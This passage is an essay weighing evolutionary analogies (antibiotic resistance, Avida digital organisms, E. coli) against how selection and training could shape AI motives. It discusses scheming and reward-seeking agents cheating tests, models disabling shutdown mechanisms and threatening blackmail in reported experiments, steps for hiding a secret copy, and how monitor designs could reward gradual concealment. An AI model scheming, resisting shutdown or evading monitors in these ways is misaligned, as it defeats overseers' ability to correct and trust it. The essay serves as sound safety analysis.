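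Suppose a million agents are loose on the internet and 100 of them have some way of evading detection. In each round, defenders remove 99% of the ordinary agents but only half of the evaders, and each survivor makes one copy to replace itself. After one round, about 10,000 ordinary agents and 50 evaders remain. After three rounds, about one ordinary agent and 12 evaders remain. If the evaders can then make three copies each per round, they will recover, and nearly all of the new population will be agents that the defenders are bad at finding. If the defenders had removed only half of the ordinary agents too, evasion would have given no advantage.

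If none of the million agents can evade detection at first, the ability has to arise by chance, say in one of every million copies. The defenders again remove 99% of the agents in each round. The survivors make about 10,000 copies in the first round, 100 in the second and one in the third, so the chance that an evader appears before the agents die out is only about 1%. The chance would be higher if the agents copied themselves faster. Still, strong but imperfect control can succeed when the ability to evade it doesn't exist yet, because it leaves few copies in which that ability could arise. The argument from antibiotics is therefore strongest when some agents can already evade detection.

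Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in a review in *Infection and Drug Resistance*, attribute the wide spread of resistance genes mainly to horizontal gene transfer, in which bacteria acquire genes from sources other than their parent cell. A patient's infection can therefore become resistant without any of its bacteria evolving a new defence. This kind of spread is hard to measure in generations. According to Wellcome Leap's *Resistance Networks Program Description* (2026), nobody has directly measured how fast the bacterial lineages that concern the programme acquire resistance.

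Selection by antibiotics can also modify existing genes. In a biology dissertation, Nathan Grassi studied how resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime evolves in blaTEM, a gene that bacteria carry on plasmids. The gene already codes for an enzyme that breaks down penicillin and related drugs, and mutations can make the enzyme work against cefotaxime as well. This goes further than spreading an existing gene, but it still only adjusts an enzyme that already works. The usual cases of antibiotic resistance therefore give little support to the idea that containment would quickly build a complex trait from nothing.

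Antibiotic resistance is not a strategic trait either, because an enzyme that destroys an antibiotic doesn't respond to what the doctor believes or plans. Containment favours any variant it misses, and the simplest ways of being missed are likely to arise first. An agent on a forgotten server would survive a shutdown just as well as one that had lied about its location.

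## The view that selection mostly chooses among strategies training has supplied

A language model that has learned to predict human writing may be able to lie about its location without any selection for lying. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had learned only to predict text. It continued a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. David gives her a lukewarm reference and spoils her chances. Writing this requires keeping track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know, and a deceiver has to keep track of much the same things.

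On this view, a model has already learned to plan, bargain and deceive during pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Selection only needs to change when and how often the model uses these abilities, which can happen quickly. Suppose a model conceals its mistakes in one of every 1,000 situations where it could, and each round of further training doubles the odds. After ten rounds, it conceals them more than half the time.

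A model that can write about a deceiver isn't necessarily one itself, just as a crime novelist can invent a convincing poisoner without poisoning anyone. Marks and colleagues think that pre-training gives a model many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. Part of their evidence is a study in which models trained to misbehave in one narrow way began to misbehave more generally. The training strengthened an internal feature that also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training text, so the feature seems to have existed already. But Marks and colleagues caution that features left over from pre-training may be easier to find than new ones, in which case this kind of evidence would exaggerate how much models reuse what they learned in pre-training.

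### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris gave a more general account of such changes in December 2025, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They call any computation inside a model that affects its actions a "cognitive pattern". For example, a cleaning robot might have a pattern that makes it grab whatever looks like trash near the centre of its view. A pattern has influence to the extent that the model would act differently without it. One can roughly measure this by disabling the pattern, perhaps by setting some weights to zero, and calculating how much the probabilities of the model's actions change. If grabbing trash earns a reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuits that led to the grabbing, and the pattern gains influence.

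Because patterns don't leave copies the way bacteria do, the nearest thing to a generation here is one weight update, which carries over most of the old weights but gives some patterns more influence and others less.

Mallen and Shlegeris call a pattern a motivation if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to some outcome. The outcome can be as trivial as a closing bracket after every opening one, so a model can have motivations in this sense without being goal-directed in any interesting way.

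Their main claim is that a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets the pattern selected. They apply this to a coding agent, using a diagram of causes and effects. The agent's actions affect how many tests its code passes and what score it gets from a reward model, a second model that rates its work. These add up to the reward, which determines which patterns have influence once people are using the agent. That influence has further effects, which might include power over the long-term future.

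Suppose that one of the tests contains a mistake, so correct code fails it. An agent that wants to do what its developers intended writes correct code, reports the faulty test and loses some reward. Agents with other motives may cheat by writing code that returns whatever the test expects, and all those that cheat get the same reward. A reward-seeker cheats because it wants the reward. A schemer wants something beyond training, such as power years from now, and cheats because a high reward helps it reach deployment with its motives intact. Another agent might have a patchwork of narrow motives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge, and one of these might be to pass every test.

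Schemers, reward-seekers and kludges could behave very differently after training. Mallen and Shlegeris expect schemers to try to gain long-term power and reward-seekers to keep following whatever incentives they meet. Some kludges would act much as they did in training. Rewarding agents for cheating on tests over ten thousand rounds therefore doesn't select for scheming in particular, because it favours reward-seeking just as much.

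Developers can try to tell these motives apart by offering an agent a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, so the developers retrain or discard it, but a schemer that recognises the test declines. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore worry that testing may favour competent schemers if developers have no other way to identify them. But a schemer has to tell real opportunities from traps, and a single mistake could expose it.

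### What depends on the starting odds

When several motives produce the same behaviour, the result depends on how likely each one was to form in the first place. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian updating, in which evidence revises a prior probability. In a simple version with two motives, A and B,

final odds of A over B = starting odds × sⁿ

where s is the factor by which one round of training favours A over B, and n is the number of rounds. Let A be reward-seeking and B the motive that the developers intended. If B starts out 20 times as likely but each round favours A by 10%, A overtakes it in the 32nd round. If both motives lead to the same behaviour, s is 1, and B is still 20 times as likely after a million rounds.

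Training also can't reward an action that never occurs. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. If a way of cheating turns up once in a million attempts and training consists of 100,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that it never appears. A model that is penalized a few times early in training for crude cheating may also never try a subtler method that would have worked.

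Mallen and Shlegeris discuss several influences on the starting odds, which favour different motives. Imitation of human text favours the motives found in the text, though they expect this influence to shrink as companies use more reinforcement learning. A single general motive may take fewer parameters to store than a patchwork of motives, which would favour reward-seeking and scheming. There are also a great many possible long-term goals, and nearly all of them would give an agent a reason to scheme. But a schemer has to work out why earning reward serves its goal, and training may favour patterns that skip this step. If a schemer does nothing in training except earn reward, its original goal may also weaken from disuse.

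The model doesn't quantify these influences, so it doesn't yet predict which motive will win. The argument from the number of possible goals seems particularly weak, since it doesn't show which goals training is likely to produce. For example, possible strings of random letters far outnumber English sentences, but language models mostly write English.

Mallen has since written that the model leaves out the effects of reflection and deliberation, which might turn out to be the main cause of AI motives. Culture strongly shaped human motives, as did selection among our ancestors, and Mallen expects AI motives to keep changing during deployment, particularly if AI systems get better at remembering and communicating. An agent that reasoned its way to a new goal would acquire it without any rounds of selection. If the agent then saved its reasoning in a memory that other agents read, the goal could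 spread without changing their weights.

### Self-protection without selection for it

An agent might also reason its way to protecting itself. This is the idea behind instrumental convergence, which Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed it up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The argument requires an agent that has an unfinished goal, can foresee that a shutdown would prevent it from reaching that goal, can avoid the shutdown, and has no stronger reason to allow it.

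For example, suppose an agent cares only about finishing a report, and there is a 50% chance that someone will switch it off first. It can disable the switch, but anyone who notices will stop it immediately. If the chance of being noticed is 30%, disabling the switch raises the agent's chance of finishing from 50% to 70%. If the chance of being noticed is 60%, disabling the switch lowers the agent's chance of finishing to 40%, so it should leave the switch alone. The agent can work this out using the goal and the planning ability that training gave it, even if none of its predecessors ever had to survive a shutdown.

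A reader discussing Boudry's essay on the newsletter site of Human Progress cited a theorem by the AI researcher Alex Turner. The theorem shows that in many decision problems, keeping options open is best for most possible goals. In a simple case, switching an agent off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it choose among three others. If the agent's preferences are random, there is a three-in-four chance that its favourite outcome requires staying on.

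The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also considers agents with random desires. He finds that rationality biases them towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. Its argument is roughly that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. Even if this is right, the agent with the report still has a reason to avoid a shutdown.

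Boudry objects that nobody has to give AI systems random goals. He argues in his essay for Human Progress that designers can keep every goal subject to further instructions. He later gave the example of an intelligent drone with orders to find a target and blow itself up. A reader pointed out that the drone must still preserve itself until it reaches the target. Boudry answered that it would not care if someone overruled the order and switched it off.

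The drone is a good counterexample to the claim that every intelligent agent will want to survive indefinitely. But an agent that protects itself only until its task is finished could still cause trouble if the task is running a company for ten years. Developers may also fail to train the agent to follow the condition they intended. If the reward depends only on finished work, an agent that ignores an order to stop may get more reward than one that obeys. Another reader told Boudry about experiments by Palisade Research in which some language models disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, sometimes despite explicit instructions not to interfere with it.

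### Whether AI deception is real

Boudry regards such behaviour as role-play. He says the same of an experiment described in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, in which Claude threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to prevent its own shutdown. Boudry argues that models learn from text full of scheming people and continue a story as the setting suggests. He quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it will write romance in a romance novel. The experimenters accepted part of this criticism. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they say their prompts may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, inclining the model to use every detail it was given.

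Further evidence for the role-play account is that when researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that later training would favour this goal, which is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, recommend describing apparent deception as role-play, so that people can use familiar psychological words without crediting models with human characteristics they lack.

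*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would interpret for wild chimpanzees, but he eventually concluded that Nim had mostly been imitating his trainers.

Boudry's narrow definition of deception also excludes these cases. A moth's wing markings fit the definition because genes for them spread when the markings fool predators. In Boudry's view, a deployed language model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. But companies can train new models on users' ratings, and customers can keep whichever agents get results. During training, a pattern can also gain influence by misleading the reward model, which is very close to the feedback loop Boudry requires. He might reply that a pattern isn't a cohesive agent, but a gene isn't one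 either.

Role-play can spread through selection. A car dealer might have two AI sales agents that hide faults from buyers, one because it is playing a pushy salesman and the other because it wants to maximise its sales. If they sell the same number of cars, a dealer who keeps the best sellers will keep both. Boudry accepts that AI systems without stable motives can do serious harm, so he warns against giving them free access to email and bank accounts. But he thinks taking over the world would require long-term plans and goals that persist from one situation to the next.

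The reason an agent lies matters more when circumstances change. If the first sales agent lies because its prompt resembles a story about a crooked dealer, a different prompt may stop it, but the second agent would probably look for another way to sell the car. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly thinks it matters whether models are directly imitating scheming AIs, even if we set aside whether everything they do is role-play. Artificial tests can still be useful if everything models do is role-play. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* points out that developers train a model to play one character, the helpful assistant, consistently. An odd scenario can therefore show what this character does in unusual circumstances.

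Krier objects more broadly to the assumption that advanced AI must come "packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own". In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group he had criticised, replies that talking about AI motives helps to predict behaviour. Both could be right, since a kludge can have predictable motives without any overall goal. Dung and Thormann (2026) call philosophers "inflationists" if they think that mental states play a key role in explaining what language models do. We can measure how often agents mislead people, or whether they change their story when someone becomes suspicious, without settling that dispute.

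### Sober and Neander on what selection explains

Philosophers of biology have also argued about whether selection creates traits or only chooses among them. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober imagines a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but to explain why a particular child can, we would have to look at that child's lessons. Sober thinks natural selection similarly explains which variants prevail in a population, while inheritance and development explain why an individual has its traits.

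Karen Neander replied in 1988 that this overlooks cumulative selection, in which each retained change becomes the starting point for the next. When selection makes an intermediate form common, the next useful change can occur in more individuals. Selection therefore helps to explain how complex variants come to exist. In the earlier example of agents that track what users believe, the spread of tracking made deception a hundred times more likely to appear. Neander would say this partly explains how deceivers arose. Sober could accept the calculation and still say that selection doesn't explain why any particular agent deceives. Neander's question of how a trait comes to exist is the relevant one for estimating how many generations it needs.

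Suppose a company tries 1,000 AI sales agents and keeps the best 50, all of which hide faults from buyers. On Sober's account, the company's choice explains why its remaining agents are deceptive, but each agent's training and prompt explain why that agent deceives. A better selection rule would have kept more of the honest agents without making any agent more honest. Neander's argument matters if the company builds its next agents by modifying those 50. Every new variant then starts from an agent that already hides faults, so more elaborate deceptions, such as forging a service history to match, are more likely to appear.

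Reinforcement learning fits the classroom comparison less well, because rewards change the model itself, as lessons change a child. If training only strengthens a pattern of concealment that already works, it is still mostly selecting among existing strategies. But a long series of updates might also combine previously separate patterns, which would help create a new strategy.

If human text supplied the strategies ready-made, much of the cumulative selection behind them has already happened, among our ancestors and in human cultures. AI systems would then not have to repeat the long history of selection that Boudry describes. Human text helps less with strategies that people have never used, such as coordinating thousands of copies of oneself. AI systems might design these by reasoning, but if they had to evolve them, the number of generations would depend heavily on whether the intermediate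 steps brought any reward.

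## Whether intermediate steps must be rewarded: experiments with digital organisms

Biologists can rarely check whether each step towards a complex trait was beneficial, because most of the intermediate forms died out long ago. Computer programs that copy themselves are easier to study, since researchers can save every ancestor and repeat the experiment under different conditions. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used such programs to test whether a complex trait can evolve without rewards for the intermediate steps. They rewarded some populations for simple abilities as well as a complex one, and others only for the complex one, then counted how many populations evolved it.

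### How Avida works

The experiments used Avida, software that grew out of the same line of research as Tierra. Each organism is a loop of instructions, taken from a set of 26, that runs on its own simulated processor. To reproduce, it has to copy its instructions one at a time and then divide. The offspring goes into the parent's cell or one of the eight cells around it on a grid, replacing any organism already there. Because space is limited, organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. The experimenters don't choose the parents, but they do decide what earns an organism extra processing time.

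Each population began as 3,600 identical copies of a program with 50 instructions. Fifteen of these did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing. Each time an organism copied an instruction, it had a 0.25% chance of writing a random one instead. Each new genome also had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. The ancestor's offspring therefore carried 0.225 mutations on average.

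An organism could earn extra processing time by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 ones and zeros. Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, did any logic. It compared two strings and gave a 0 wherever both had a 1, and a 1 everywhere else. An organism could perform any of the nine functions by combining nand operations with instructions that read, moved and output the strings.

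| Functions | Fewest nand operations needed | Processing speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The hardest function, EQU (short for "equals"), gives a 1 at each position where two strings match, so 1100 and 1010 produce 1001. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. The ancestor could not perform even the simplest function, and no single mutation would have enabled it to. The rewards multiply, so an organism that performs all nine functions runs about 33.5 million times as fast as one of the same length that performs none.

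Avida measures time in updates. In one update, the average organism executes 30 instructions. The ancestor needed 189 to produce an offspring, so each run of 100,000 updates lasted 15,873 "ancestral generations". These are a unit of time, and the real number of generations varies because organisms evolve to reproduce faster or slower. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* (Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski, 2015) describes a later experiment in which 100,000 updates amounted to about 11,200 generations for the descendants of one ancestor and only 2,800 for another ancestor's descendants, which spent more of their time on logic.

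### What happened when the steps went unrewarded

When all nine functions earned a reward, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations (46%). The researchers then withheld the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, testing all 36 combinations with ten populations each. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations (34%), and the difference could be due to chance. It evolved at least once under every combination, so it could evolve without a reward for any one or two of the simpler functions.

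In another 50 populations, only EQU was rewarded, and none evolved it. These populations produced more genotypes than the populations with all nine rewards (21.5 million on average, against 12.2 million), because their genomes tended to be smaller and they reproduced faster. The reward for EQU was as large as before, but it could not affect selection until some organism performed EQU.

Zero successes in 50 populations doesn't rule out EQU evolving without rewards for intermediate steps. If each population had a 6% chance of success, all 50 would still fail about 5% of the time, so longer runs or larger populations might have produced it occasionally. But the difference between 23 successes and zero is far too large to be due to chance.

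*The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* (Nelson and Sanford, 2011) helps to explain the gap. Nelson and Sanford ran Avida 20 times for about 10,000 generations without rewarding any function. Seven of the simpler functions arose anyway, most of them in nearly every run, but they stayed rare. At its peak, NOT was present in an average of 97 of a possible 3,600 organisms, and NOR in about two. XOR and EQU never arose. A reward for NOR would have let those two organisms multiply into thousands, giving the next useful mutation many more chances to occur. Neander had this effect in mind when she argued that selection helps to create complex traits.

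EQU was slow to evolve even when every step was rewarded. More than half of the populations still lacked it after 15,873 ancestral generations. Boudry's lower figure of thousands of generations would be about right for EQU, though there is no particular reason to think that a drive for survival is equally hard to evolve. The figure also doesn't account for how many copies each generation contained. At the ancestor's rate of reproduction, a run involved about 57 million births. A company that tested ten randomly altered agents per round would need 5.7 million rounds to produce as many.

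### One lineage in detail

Lenski and colleagues traced one population that evolved EQU back to its ancestor. EQU first appeared at update 27,450, after about 4,360 ancestral generations. Along the line leading to the genotype that eventually dominated the population, it appeared at mutational step 111, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed genetically from its parent. In most generations the genome was copied perfectly, so there were about 39 generations for every step. Mistaking steps for generations would make evolution look about 39 times faster than it was.

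Of the 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Thirteen of the beneficial steps gave the organism a logic function that its parent lacked, and some of these also removed a simpler one. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness only slightly, but two cut it by more than half. One of these, step 110, destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genotype, and the next mutation in the line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the step 110 mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, the function disappeared, which showed that the mutation was necessary, at least in that genome.

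To find out how many parts EQU needed, they replaced each of that organism's 60 instructions in turn with one that did nothing. For 35 of the 60, this destroyed EQU, which shows that it is a complex trait. The organism also needed 22 of those 35 instructions for simpler functions. Thirty-four of the 35 had appeared before any organism in the line performed EQU, so they did not originate for that purpose. Eight of these came from the original ancestor, and the other 26 arose later.

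The 23 successful populations took between 51 and 721 steps to evolve EQU, although 16 well-chosen mutations could have been enough. The parents of the first organisms to perform EQU could already perform between four and eight of the simpler functions, with a median of seven. In 19 of the populations, a single mutation then completed EQU.

An observer who tested the traced lineage only for EQU would have seen no progress for over 4,000 generations, and then the complete ability would have appeared in a single birth. Tests for the simpler functions would have given much earlier warning. If complex strategic traits arise in a similar way, tests for finished schemes are a poor guide to how close AI systems are to having such traits, and tests for the component abilities would be more useful. However, most of those components are harmless and common, and in Avida even a population with all eight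 simpler functions might never evolve EQU.

### Whether the rewards stacked the deck

The intelligent design proponent William Dembski complained that the simulation's result was built into its starting conditions, according to *Evolving Complex Stuff* (2004), a Panda's Thumb blog post replying to him. The experimenters had chosen a trait that organisms could build from simpler functions, and rewarded them for each of those functions. Lenski and colleagues had expected readers to say that they "stacked the deck". They answered that useful simpler functions are "precisely what evolutionary theory requires", and noted that EQU never evolved when the simpler functions were not rewarded.

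This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that selection can't build a trait with dozens of interdependent parts. The researchers chose the rewards but not the route to EQU. Different populations evolved different programs for it, and each of the simpler functions was missing from the parent of at least one first EQU performer. The objection is stronger against using the 23 successes to predict what will happen elsewhere, because the experiment shows what happens when intermediate steps are rewarded, not whether a wild environment or a market for AI agents rewards them.

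Barton and Zuidema largely share this reading. They say EQU evolved much as one would expect, given a reward system that made the steps towards it fit. They also suggest that such steps might be common. We usually picture fitness as a landscape with two horizontal directions, where it is easy to get stuck on a small hill, but a real genome can change in a very large number of directions, so at least one is more likely to lead up. Whether rewarded steps exist for a given trait is still an empirical question.

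Nelson and Sanford object that the rewards in Avida are too large. Even the smallest doubles an organism's speed, whereas beneficial mutations in nature rarely have such large effects. When they set every reward at 7.5% or less, no functions evolved, and populations that already had them lost them. At 25%, an average of 5.8 of the nine functions evolved. They conclude that selection stops working on benefits below a certain size.

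The threshold probably reflects Avida's high mutation rate more than any general weakness of selection. In Nelson and Sanford's runs, a genome of 100 instructions picked up 0.85 mutations per generation. If a function depends on ten of those instructions, mutations will damage it in roughly 8% of copies, which is enough to cancel a 7.5% advantage. Nelson and Sanford also mention an experiment in which a mutation with an advantage of only about 1.4% took over a population of *E. coli* bacteria within 2,000 generations. A step therefore needs a larger reward when copying preserves it less reliably. Copying a model's weights is practically exact, so even a tiny advantage could spread that way, but a habit that retraining often erases would need a much larger advantage.

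### Steps that do harm

The harmful mutation at step 110 suggests that not every step has to be rewarded. In 3 of the 23 successful populations, the first organism to perform EQU depended on a mutation that had been harmful when it appeared one step earlier. Biologists call this crossing a fitness valley, because the lineage passes through a worse form to reach a better one.

Barton and Zuidema find these cases less surprising than Lenski and colleagues did. A harmful mutation usually survives for a few generations before selection removes it, and a second mutation may rescue it in that time. The chance of a rescue depends on the product of the two mutation rates, so it is very sensitive to how high they are. Avida's rate of one error in 400 copied instructions is 25 million times the limit that Boudry and Friederich cite for cells with a nucleus. Its number of mutations per genome is less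 unusual, because natural genomes are much longer, but a rescue needs a mutation at a particular place. Barton and Zuidema therefore think selection would be unlikely to establish such pairs of mutations in most real organisms, though they mention some biological examples.

*Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) tested whether harmful mutations matter in the long run by blocking them. Covert's 2010 dissertation, *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, which includes an earlier version of the experiments, explains the method. The software tested each mutated offspring before it entered the population. If the mutation was harmful, the software either undid it or drew new mutations until one was not harmful. The populations held up to 10,000 organisms, with genomes fixed at 50 instructions, and ran for about 45,000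 generations.

When Covert blocked harmful mutations, the populations ended up with significantly lower fitness than normal ones. Some of the harmful mutations in normal populations had produced intermediate forms from which organisms could reach a better design. At least one population under each method of blocking still matched the best of the normal ones, so high fitness was possible without harmful mutations, but most blocked populations didn't reach it. When Covert blocked neutral mutations as well, the populations hardly adapted at all.

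Harmful mutations that turned out to be useful were very rare. In a later blog post, Covert counts only 36 harmful mutations that later became beneficial in combination with another mutation, across the histories of 50 normal populations. Only 11 of these were necessary for further progress, about one for every four or five populations. The benefit of harmful mutations also shrank or vanished when Covert and colleagues made the mutation rate much higher or much lower. *From Bad to Good* (Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers, 2006) provides some support from outside Avida. In its simulation of RNA molecules, harmful mutations became established almost as often as beneficial ones, partly because their effects turned beneficial along the way.

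The ability to cross such valleys did not help the populations rewarded only for EQU. The traced lineage crossed a valley one mutation wide, which is very different from assembling 35 instructions with no reward for intermediate steps. Selection among AI systems could be worse at crossing valleys than Avida is. If a company keeps only its best-scoring agent in each round, a variant that scores slightly worse leaves no copies in which a later change could make up for the loss. However, a developer can deliberately keep a weaker variant because it looks promising, which neither Avida nor nature can do.

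### Rewards that come from other organisms

In the 2003 experiment, the researchers gave larger rewards for harder functions. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) gave organisms, called hosts, the same resources whether they performed a hard function or an easy one, though hosts had to perform at least one logic function to get any. All the hosts could perform NOT at the start. The researchers also introduced parasites into half of the populations. A parasite could infect any host that shared a function with it, and took 80% of that host's processing time.

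EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. The runs lasted 500,000 updates, or about 7,900 generations at the ancestral host's pace. That is half as many generations as in the 2003 experiment, although these populations could be four times as large.

Complexity gives hosts no protection in this version of Avida. A parasite that can perform EQU infects an EQU host as easily as a NOT parasite infects a NOT host. The result therefore can't be explained by an arms race in which hosts need ever more complex defences, as gazelles need more speed to outrun faster cheetahs. Hosts could have kept switching between simple functions, from NOT to NAND when NOT parasites became common and back again once those parasites had died out.

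Hosts couldn't escape the parasites by going back to NOT, because the parasites kept their old abilities. Zaman and colleagues call this the parasites' "memory" of earlier hosts. A typical host performed one function, whereas parasites often performed four or five. Hosts had to find a function that few parasites could perform yet, and it was usually a harder one because parasites could already perform the easy ones.

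The researchers tested this explanation in two experiments. In the first, they removed the memory that a varied parasite population provides. They selected a single mutant host that resisted the current parasite, then a single mutant parasite that could infect that host, and repeated this for 50 rounds. These hosts became no more complex than hosts that evolved without parasites. In the second experiment, they took the parasites from halfway through the original runs and stopped them from evolving further. Hosts facing this fixed set became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could evolve in response.

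Parasites did not inherently favour complexity. When Zaman and colleagues started with hosts that already performed EQU, the hosts quickly became simpler, because parasites were not attacking hosts that performed the easy functions. Complexity then levelled off at about the same level as in the original runs. Single mutations that swapped one function for another were also more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved alone. Past selection had made new variants easier to produce, which biologists call potentiation.

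The steps towards EQU were still rewarded in this experiment, since each new function let a host escape some of its parasites for a while. The increasing rewards arose as the parasites evolved, rather than being set by the researchers.

### Which AI settings reward partial versions of a strategic trait

Avida's organisms do arithmetic on strings of bits. EQU is not a goal-directed trait, let alone a strategic one, so the 4,360 generations it took can't be applied to deception by AI agents. The dependence on rewarded steps is more likely to carry over, because selection of any kind can only spread what already exists. In an AI setting, it therefore matters whether a partial strategy is rewarded.

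Bargaining is probably the clearest case in which intermediate steps are rewarded. Suppose a company copies whichever sales agents get the best prices. An agent that doesn't reveal its lowest acceptable price will do a little better than one that does. If it also notices when a buyer is in a hurry, it can hold out longer, and if it invents a rival bidder, it may do better still. Each of these tricks works without the next one, so selection can add them one at a time. This resembles the populations of digital organisms in which all nine functions earned a reward.

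Evolving the ability to hide from a shutdown looks more like evolving EQU when only EQU is rewarded. An agent trying to keep a secret copy of itself running would have to recognise that a shutdown was coming, get access to another server, move its files there and cover its tracks. If it did everything except cover its tracks, its owner would find the copy and delete both the copy and the original. Selection for survival alone would therefore do little to favour the early steps.

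But the parts of a strategy can be rewarded for other reasons. Of the 35 instructions that EQU needed, 22 were also necessary for simpler, rewarded functions. An agent that maintains a company's computers routinely gets access to servers and moves files, and customers will pay for an agent that does this well. Predicting what a supervisor will notice helps an agent write clear reports. A company could end up selecting for nearly every part of the hiding strategy without rewarding an agent for hiding. The last part might then take only a small change, as in Avida, where one mutation usually completed EQU.

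The design of oversight also affects whether partial concealment is rewarded. Suppose a monitor gives each agent a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and training subtracts this score from the agent's reward. An agent that lowers its score from 60 to 55 by wording a report more carefully gains five points, and each further improvement adds more. Now suppose an auditor instead removes any agent whose records contain a false entry. An agent that falsifies one record but forgets to change the matching one does worse than an honest agent. The second arrangement puts a fitness valley between honesty and skilled concealment, as long as the auditor catches most of the clumsy attempts. It does not protect against an agent that can already conceal things well.

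Punishing the simple version of a trait can either hinder or help the complex version. Mallen and Shlegeris suggested that a model penalised early for crude cheating might never try the subtler kind. Ostrowski and colleagues found that a penalty helped the more complex trait in Avida, where some organisms used much of the same code to perform both AND and the more complex EQU. Populations showed the largest gains in EQU only after they had lost AND. Losing AND would otherwise have lowered fitness, so penalising it opened a route to those gains. Penalties for crude lies could conceivably encourage subtle lies in the same way, if the habit of telling crude lies were holding the subtle ones back.

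Many strategic traits also require an agent to act differently in different circumstances, for example by lying only when nobody can check. In Avida, some organisms in changing environments evolved a simple version of this, sensing which environment they were in and running different code in each. In a follow-up experiment described in the International Society for Artificial Life's overview of Avida, researchers killed any organism that had reached one of the intermediate stages, and the effect on later evolution showed that those stages had been important. This suggests that removing AI agents with an early form of conditional dishonesty could delay the full version, even if nobody can yet recognise it when it appears.

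Monitors that improve in response to the agents they catch could act like Zaman's parasites. If developers keep every old test and add a new one for each trick they discover, an agent can't go back to its old tricks and has to find new ones, which may be harder to detect. But every host in Avida had to perform some function to get resources, and every function exposed it to parasites, whereas an honest agent has nothing for a monitor to find. Better monitoring should therefore push agents towards more elaborate deception only where honest work brings too little reward to compete.

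## How long new abilities took in bacteria and yeast

The organisms in Avida started with little more than the ability to copy themselves. A real bacterium starts with thousands of working genes, so an ability that looks new may need only a small change to existing ones. Even then, the wait can vary widely. Two laboratories evolved the same ability in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, one in weeks and the other in about 15 years.

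### Twelve flasks since 1988

Richard Lenski, who later worked on the EQU study, started the slower experiment on 24 February 1988. He filled 12 flasks with a glucose solution and added *E. coli* descended from a single cell. Every day he moved 1% of each population to a new flask, according to Michigan State University. The bacteria double between six and seven times before the glucose runs out, and each doubling counts as a generation. Nobody picks which cells go into the new flask, so selection is blind, although people designed the conditions.

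In the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, researchers freeze a sample of each population every 500 generations. They can thaw the cells years later to compare them with their descendants or let them evolve again. The experiment's *Return of the coli* (2025) puts the count at 82,000 generations on 10 September 2025, when the experiment resumed in Michigan after several years in Texas. The team froze the samples for generation 82,500 soon afterwards. At the usual pace, the count would reach about 85,000 by the end of 2026.

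### How one population came to use citrate

The flasks also contain citrate, which many bacteria can eat. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) explain in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that the recipe dates from 1950, when extra citrate helped microbiologists kill unwanted bacteria with penicillin. Later laboratories kept the citrate even though they didn't need it. Each flask starts the day with about 12 citrate molecules for every molecule of glucose.

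*E. coli* can't normally feed on citrate when oxygen is present. Its *citT* gene encodes a transporter protein that brings citrate into the cell, but it switches this gene on only when there is no oxygen. Lenski's flasks are well aerated, so the bacteria couldn't use the large supply of citrate in them, even though they had most of what they needed to do so.

By generation 31,500, one of the 12 populations contained a few cells that could use a little of the citrate. By about generation 33,000, some of their descendants could use all of it within a day. These cells took over, and the population grew to several times its former size. None of the other 11 populations has evolved this ability.

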